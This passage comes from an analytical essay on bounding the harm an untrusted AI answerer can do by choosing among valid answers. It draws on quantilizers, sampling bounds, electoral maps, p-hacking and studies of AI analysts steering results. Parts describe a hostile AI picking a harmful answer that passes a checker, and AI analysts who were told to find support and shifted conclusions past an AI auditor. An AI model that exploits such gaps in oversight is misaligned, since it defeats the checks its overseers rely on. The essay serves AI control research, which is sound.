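Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the stated reward differed from the real aim. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and a system that maximised this reward learned to fall over. The quantilizers imitated the human demonstrations that scored best on the stated reward.

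The quantilizers did better at the real aim than the reward maximisers in all three tasks. But they did substantially better than plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two. Carey's claim in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong. The guarantee applied only to the pinball game, where the quantilizers did worse than imitation.

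### Estimating the harmful share from samples

Users could try to measure the harmful share by drawing valid answers at random and testing each one for harm. If a fraction p of the valid answers is harmful, n random draws include no harmful answer with probability (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. If none of the n answers is harmful, users can be 95% confident that the harmful share is below about 3/n.

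Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 participants and warns that seeing no harm doesn't prove that a treatment is harmless. A 95% confidence level may be too low if a mistake would be disastrous. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* describes a formula for other levels. At 99.9%, the limit is about 6.9/n.

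The rule works only if the tests would have detected any harm, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells researchers to ask how thoroughly and for how long anyone looked. If a test detects only one harmful answer in ten, the limit rises from 3/n to 30/n. In Gwern's story, the reviewers would have overlooked a missing password in every plan, so their 50 clean results set no limit on that kind of harm, even though the rule would seem to put the harmful share below 6%.

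Users who have a test for harm should also run it on the answer they receive. A hostile AI will then look for a harmful answer that passes. The important number is therefore the share of valid answers that are harmful but pass the test. Sampling answers and checking them with the same test cannot measure that share.

### Why clean samples can't rule out a rare harmful answer

Even with a perfect test, sampling limits the risk from a random valid answer much better than the risk from a hostile choice. After a million clean tests, a random valid answer is harmful with probability at most about three in a million, however many valid answers there are. A hostile answerer needs only one harmful answer, and the number that might remain is 3N/n:

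| Valid answers | Discretion | Harmful answers that may remain after a million clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2^10 | 10 bits | none |
| 2^20 | 20 bits | 3 |
| 2^40 | 40 bits | 3.3 million |
| 2^100 | 100 bits | 3.8 × 10^24 |

To bring this number below one, users would need more than 3N random tests, which is more than the number of valid answers. Avoiding repeats helps only a little. If exactly one valid answer is harmful, users have to test 95% of the valid answers for a 95% chance of finding it. With 2^40 valid answers, that is about a trillion tests.

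Finding examples of every kind of harm is harder still. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that, in a model with K separate kinds of bad output, seeing all of them takes on the order of K log K samples, even from the most favourable source. With 1,000 equally common kinds, testers need about 7,500 samples on average if every sample is harmful, and about 7.5 billion if only one in a million is. With far fewer samples than that, testers who add a rule to the checker for each kind of harm they find will probably miss some kinds.

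Samples are more useful when combined with a quantilizer. If a million random draws from the trusted distribution are all harmless, the distribution's harmful share is probably below three in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then picks a harmful answer with probability at most about three in 10,000, and this limit doesn't grow with N. The limit holds only if the samples come from the distribution the quantilizer uses.

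The samples must not come from the untrusted answerer, as with estimates of N. Answers that people or weaker programs have found can't replace these samples, because they may all be harmless even if many of the answers that only the strong system can find are harmful.

Fischer suggests one way to learn about D from the oracle itself. Users would ask for answers they believe to be dangerous, under constraints of varying strictness, and discard the results. If the oracle still finds dangerous answers when the constraints rule out all but one answer in a million, D probably contains at least hundreds of thousands of answers. But users need an upper limit on |D|, and a hostile oracle can make D look small by claiming to find nothing.

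## How far a choice among valid answers moves results

A count in bits measures how finely an answerer can select among valid answers, but not how much the choice matters. In elections and statistics, where people have measured the effects of such choices, a few bits of choice are often enough to reverse a result.

### A password that unlocks a million bits

Wentworth proved that bits of optimization can't increase as an effect spreads. He also conjectured that observing k more bits about its surroundings lets a system exert at most k more bits of optimization. For this conjecture, he measured optimization by how many bits of an arbitrary message the system could write into the outcome.

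The conjecture holds for a lamp that lights when exactly one of its two switches is up. Suppose a system controls one switch, and the other is equally likely to be up or down. If the system can't see the other switch, the lamp is lit half the time whatever the system does. If it can see the other switch, it can decide whether the lamp is lit, so observing one bit gives it one bit of control.

A channel guarded by a password is an exception to this pattern. Suppose the channel can carry a million bits, but the system must send a random 50-bit password with its message, and the channel outputs zero if the password is wrong. A system that doesn't know the password guesses it correctly one time in 2^50, so on average about a billionth of a bit gets through. If the system observes the password first, the whole message gets through, so observing 50 bits adds a million bits of optimization.

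This refutes the idea that limiting what an answerer knows limits, bit for bit, what it can do. But the limits based on counting options still hold. The guess and the message together have 1,000,050 binary digits, so the system had that many bits of discretion before it learned anything. The password only made them useful. The outcome also never carries more bits than the action, as one would expect from Wentworth's theorem about distance.

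A follow-up analysis concluded that there is no limit to how much control a single observed bit can give, provided a mechanism already exists that grants that control in response to the bit. Users build many of these mechanisms themselves. For example, a 50-bit field in an answer is harmless if a clerk files it away, but it could do a lot of damage if a server accepts it as a password.

### How far selection can shift an average

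When the stakes are a quantity, such as a cost, selection can move its average only by a limited amount. Russo and Zou (2016) proved this limit in *How much does your data exploration overfit?* while studying overfitting, the problem that also led Dwork and colleagues to their theorem.

Suppose there are m quantities φ1, …, φm with averages μ1, …, μm, and someone who has information about their actual values picks number T. Then

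|average of (φT − μT)| ≤ σ√(2I)

Here σ measures how much each quantity varies, and I is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice and the quantities, which is how much the choice reveals about them. One bit is ln 2 (about 0.69) nats, so a choice that uses k bits of information can shift the average by at most σ√(2k ln 2), which is 3.7σ for 10 bits and 5.3σ for 20. A choice among N valid answers can use at most log2 N bits.

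To prove the bound, let Δi be the average shift in φi in the cases where the choice falls on i, and let Di be the divergence between the distribution of φi in those cases and its usual distribution. The assumption about σ implies that Di is at least λΔi − λ²σ²/2 for every number λ. Setting λ = Δi/σ² gives Δi² ≤ 2σ²Di. The average of Di over the choices is at most I, so the average of Δi² is at most 2σ²I, and the average shift is at most σ√(2I).

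For example, suppose 1,024 pump designs pass a test. As far as the users know, each design's running cost is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a mean of $100,000 and a standard deviation of $1,000. An answerer that has access to the true costs and picks the most expensive design adds about $3,200 on average, within the upper limit of $3,700. With a million designs, it adds about $4,900, and the limit is $5,300. Doubling the shift takes roughly four times as many bits.

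The limit is smaller when the choice is made at random from a top fraction of the valid answers. Russo and Zou show that the average of the m0 largest of m such quantities exceeds the ordinary average by at most σ√(2 ln(m/m0)). For a quantilizer that picks from the top 1%, this limit is 3.03σ, however many valid answers there are.

The bound can also be far too high, because an answerer may use information that has nothing to do with the stakes. Russo and Zou give an example where all the numbers are independent and one of them determines which of the others to report. The choice uses about log2 m bits but doesn't shift the average. Likewise, an answerer could use all ten of its bits to choose a design whose serial number spells out a message, and the average running cost would stay the same.

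The bound also compares each answer only with its own average. If the users could have known that one pump costs twice as much as the others, an answerer that always picks that pump uses no information, so the formula gives zero. The bound therefore limits the damage an answerer can do by using what it knows about the outcome, but not the damage from answers that are bad on average.

### When extreme values are more common

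The bound assumes the quantities are sub-Gaussian, which means extreme values are at least about as rare as in a normal distribution. Formally, the average of e^(λ(φi − μi)) must be at most e^(λ²σ²/2) for every λ. Any quantity with a fixed minimum and maximum meets this condition for some σ.

Without it, the same number of bits can move an average much further. For tails somewhat heavier than normal, Russo and Zou prove a weaker limit that grows in proportion to the information instead of its square root. For even heavier tails, the growth can be exponential. The table gives the average shift, in standard deviations, when an answerer picks the largest of N independent values:

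| How the values vary | 10 bits (N = 1,024) | 20 bits (N = 1,048,576) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Exponential distribution | 6.5 | 13.4 |
| Power law: above x with probability 1/x³ | 14 | 157 |

Losses from floods, epidemics or financial crashes may resemble the last row more than the first. Users who assume a normal distribution would then expect 20 bits to shift results by at most 5.3 standard deviations, but the actual shift could be thirty times larger.

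The bound is also of little use for rare disasters. If harm counts as 1 and no harm as 0, σ can be set to 1/2. With ten bits, the limit is then 1.86, which rules nothing out because a probability can't rise by more than 1. The N-fold limit is more useful here because it is N times the small risk from a random valid answer.

### Measuring discretion by the loss

In economists' models of delegation, a principal lets a better-informed agent choose from a set of permitted actions. Economists measure the agent's discretion by the principal's expected loss when the agent chooses from this set. The number of actions in the set doesn't matter in itself.

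Suppose a city needs a flood wall, and the right height is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 metres. Only the engineer knows the right height, but she always wants the wall one metre higher than that. The city's loss is the square of the difference between the wall's height and the right height.

If the city fixes the height at 5 metres, its average loss is 8.3. If it lets the engineer choose freely, she always builds one metre too high, and the loss is 1. The best rule is a cap of 9 metres. When the right height is below 8 metres, which happens 80% of the time, the loss is still 1. Above that, she builds to 9 metres, and the average loss is 1/3. The overall average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.87.

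The next table compares several sets of permitted heights. The last column is for a hostile engineer, who always picks the worst permitted height:

| Permitted heights | Bits | Loss with the biased engineer | Loss with a hostile engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m only | 0 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 0 or 10 m | 1 | 9.3 | 58.3 |
| 2.5 or 7.5 m | 1 | 2.6 | 27.1 |
| Whole metres from 0 to 9 | 3.3 | 0.93 | 51.6 |
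| Millimetres from 0 to 9 m | 13.1 | 0.87 | 51.6 |

The number of bits is a poor guide to the loss. With the biased engineer, the losses for two one-bit sets differ by a factor of more than three, and one of the sets is worse than allowing no choice. Going from metres to millimetres adds almost ten bits but hardly changes the loss.

But calculating the loss takes knowledge that users of an untrusted AI may not have. The city has to know how the engineer's aims differ from its own and how bad each error would be. The cap of 9 metres works best if the engineer wants one extra metre, but it is six times worse than a fixed height if she is hostile. Counting valid answers needs no such assumptions, which is its main advantage over the economists' measure.

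### Electoral maps

Drawing electoral districts is a real case where researchers can measure both the number of valid answers and their effects. A map is valid if, for example, every district is connected and all have the same population. The people who draw the map may want their own party to win.

Suppose a 3 × 3 grid has one voter in each cell and must be divided into three districts, each made of three cells that connect along their edges. There are ten valid maps, so the mapmaker has 3.3 bits of discretion. If a party's four supporters live in the top-left 2 × 2 block, the party wins one seat under six maps and two seats under the other four. A mapmaker who favors the party can therefore always turn its minority of votes into a majority of seats, while a random choice among the valid maps would do so 40% of the time.

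MGGG's *The Known Sizes of Grid Metagraphs*, a table from a research group that studies redistricting, gives the counts for larger grids. A 9 × 9 grid has 706,152,947,468,301 divisions into nine equal connected districts, or about 7.06 × 10^14. The number of seats a party wins can take only ten values, from zero to nine:

| Grid and number of districts | Valid maps | Bits | Possible seat totals | Bits |
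|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3, three districts | 10 | 3.3 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 5 × 5, five districts | 4,006 | 12.0 | 6 | 2.6 |
| 7 × 7, seven districts | 158,753,814 | 27.2 | 8 | 3.0 |
| 9 × 9, nine districts | 706,152,947,468,301 | 49.3 | 10 | 3.3 |

If only the seat total matters, each total is an outcome class, and at least 46 of the 49.3 bits on the largest grid make no difference. The remaining bits, at most 3.3, can still decide who governs. A party with 40 of the 81 voters could win anywhere from one seat to eight, if its supporters live in the right places. The mapmaker can give it eight seats by putting five supporters in each of eight districts, or one seat by putting four in each of eight districts and eight in the ninth.

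Looser districting rules add bits by allowing more maps, but the number of seats stays the same. A 6 × 6 grid with six equal districts has 451,206 valid maps, or 18.8 bits. If cells may also connect at their corners, it has about six billion, or 32.5 bits. A party can still win only zero to six seats, although the extra maps may allow some of those totals for the first time.

These counts need as much care as those from other model counters. MGGG corrected some of its published numbers after finding a bug in the software that produced them.

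A real state has far more valid district maps than anyone can list, so researchers compare the enacted map with a sample of valid ones. One such comparison reached the US Supreme Court in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), a case about North Carolina's congressional map. Republicans had won ten of 13 seats under that map in 2016. An expert for the challengers used a computer to draw 3,000 maps that followed the legislature's stated criteria except for partisan advantage, then used past votes to work out who would have won each district. Democrats would have won at least one more seat under all 3,000 maps than under the enacted one, and three or four more under 77% of them.

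If none of 3,000 random maps is as favourable to Republicans as the enacted one, then with 95% confidence fewer than about one in 1,000 such maps are. The enacted map therefore reflects at least ten bits of selection, which typically shifted three or four of the 13 seats.

This calculation depends on how the expert's program draws its maps. A second expert, who used more general criteria, drew 24,518 maps, and slightly over 99% of them would have elected at least one more Democrat. That result supports a figure of only about 6.6 bits. Drawing uniformly from all valid maps wouldn't solve the problem, because mathematicians have proved that most divisions of a large grid into equal connected districts aren't compact, and few people would accept such a map.

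The Court ruled 5–4 that federal courts can't decide claims of partisan gerrymandering, so it left the map in place. Justice Elena Kagan relied on the comparison in her dissent.

### Choosing how to analyse data

A data analyst has a similar choice among defensible statistical tests. By convention, a result is significant if data at least as extreme would arise less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. That 5% applies to a single test the analyst chose in advance. An analyst who tries several defensible tests and reports the best one will find false effects more often.

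Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured how much more often by simulating 15,000 experiments for each of several situations. No simulated experiment had a real effect. The table shows how often an analyst with a given freedom could report one at the 5% level:

| The analyst may choose | False positives |
|---|---|
| Which of two outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
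| Whether to add ten more observations per group | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to take account of gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three experimental conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

An analyst who can combine these freedoms in every way has three options for the outcome, two for the sample size, four for gender and four for the conditions, which gives 3 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 96 results to choose from, or 6.6 bits. With 96 independent tests, at least one would be significant 99% of the time. The actual rate is lower, at 60.7%, because the analyses use largely the same data. About 18 independent tests would give the same rate.

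The N-fold limit therefore holds here but is loose. At a stricter threshold of 1%, it allows a false-positive rate of up to 96%, but the simulated rate was 21.5%. Choosing when to stop collecting data affects results even less than the number of bits in that choice suggests. An analyst who starts with ten observations per group and checks after each new one, up to 50, has 41 chances to stop and gets a false positive 22.1% of the time. Checking only after every 20 new observations per group leaves three chances to stop and gives a false-positive rate of 12.7%.

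Simmons and colleagues also used such freedoms in a real experiment with 20 students, who listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or another song. After the researchers adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers, those who had heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger by birth date than the others, a statistically significant difference.

Results also vary when analysts have no wish to mislead. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of 2,053 footballers and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. The teams reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 2.93 means the odds of a red card were almost three times as high for dark-skinned players. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant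 effect.

The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Their prior beliefs, their expertise and other analysts' ratings of their methods explained little of the spread in results. Someone who could pick one of the 29 reports would have 4.9 bits of discretion and could report a large bias, a small one or none. Reviewers who relied on those ratings would have had little chance of noticing that the report had been picked for its result.

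### When AI systems do the analysis

AI systems make this kind of choice easy. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran AI analysts 4,946 times on three datasets, including the footballer dataset. All analysts of a given dataset had the same question and had to estimate the same quantity, but their instructions differed. Some got neutral instructions, some were told that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and some were told to look for support for it. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected runs with serious flaws.

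This setup is close to the arrangement of answerer and checker, with the experimenters setting the answerer's aims. On a question about television news and political views, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 percentage points between the most sceptical instructions and the strongest order to find support. On a question about whether AI assistance slows programmers down, the difference was 66 points. Telling the analyst that the hypothesis was plausible made much less difference than telling it to search for support.

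The auditor rejected 57% of the runs under the strongest instructions and 21% of those under the sceptical instructions. Excluding those runs narrowed the gap but didn't close it, so some of the steering happened in analyses that passed the check. The auditor was the same language model as some of the analysts, and a stricter checker might have caught more. The analysts were weaker than current systems, and only a line in the strongest instructions gave them a reason to hide what they were doing.

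An analyst can also steer the conclusion without changing the estimates much. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), agents were told to choose, among defensible approaches, the result that best fitted a hypothesis. In five of 20 runs, one agent used a rule that counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two measures was significant, compared with one of 20 runs under the ordinary instructions. Such a rule gives the hypothesis two chances to pass without making either test stricter.

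Often only one or two choices matter. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 AI agents test six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for a large investment fund. For the growth of trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. A one-bit choice, whether to count shares or dollars, explained 95% of the variance. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points, so the other choices barely moved the estimates, however many bits they added.

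A similar choice reversed the direction of the typical estimate of how market efficiency had changed. Some agents measured how strongly successive price changes were related, ignoring whether the relation was positive or negative. Their median estimate was a rise of 1.6% a year, while agents that kept the sign had a median fall of 0.6%. Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread of estimates. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation.

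Users who know which choices matter can make them in advance. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the documented method of one of the 29 human teams and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. Their estimates clustered around the team's original estimate, so the choices the method left open had little effect.

Listing the choices is the hard part. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their analysts' work didn't fit the categories they had fixed beforehand, and at least one such decision changed a conclusion. Gao and Xiao had AI agents list the defensible choices behind ten published studies, discard the invalid ones and run the rest. For some conclusions, every valid analysis gave an effect in the published direction, but for one study only 22% did. The published texts mostly didn't mention the choices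 most capable of overturning their conclusions.
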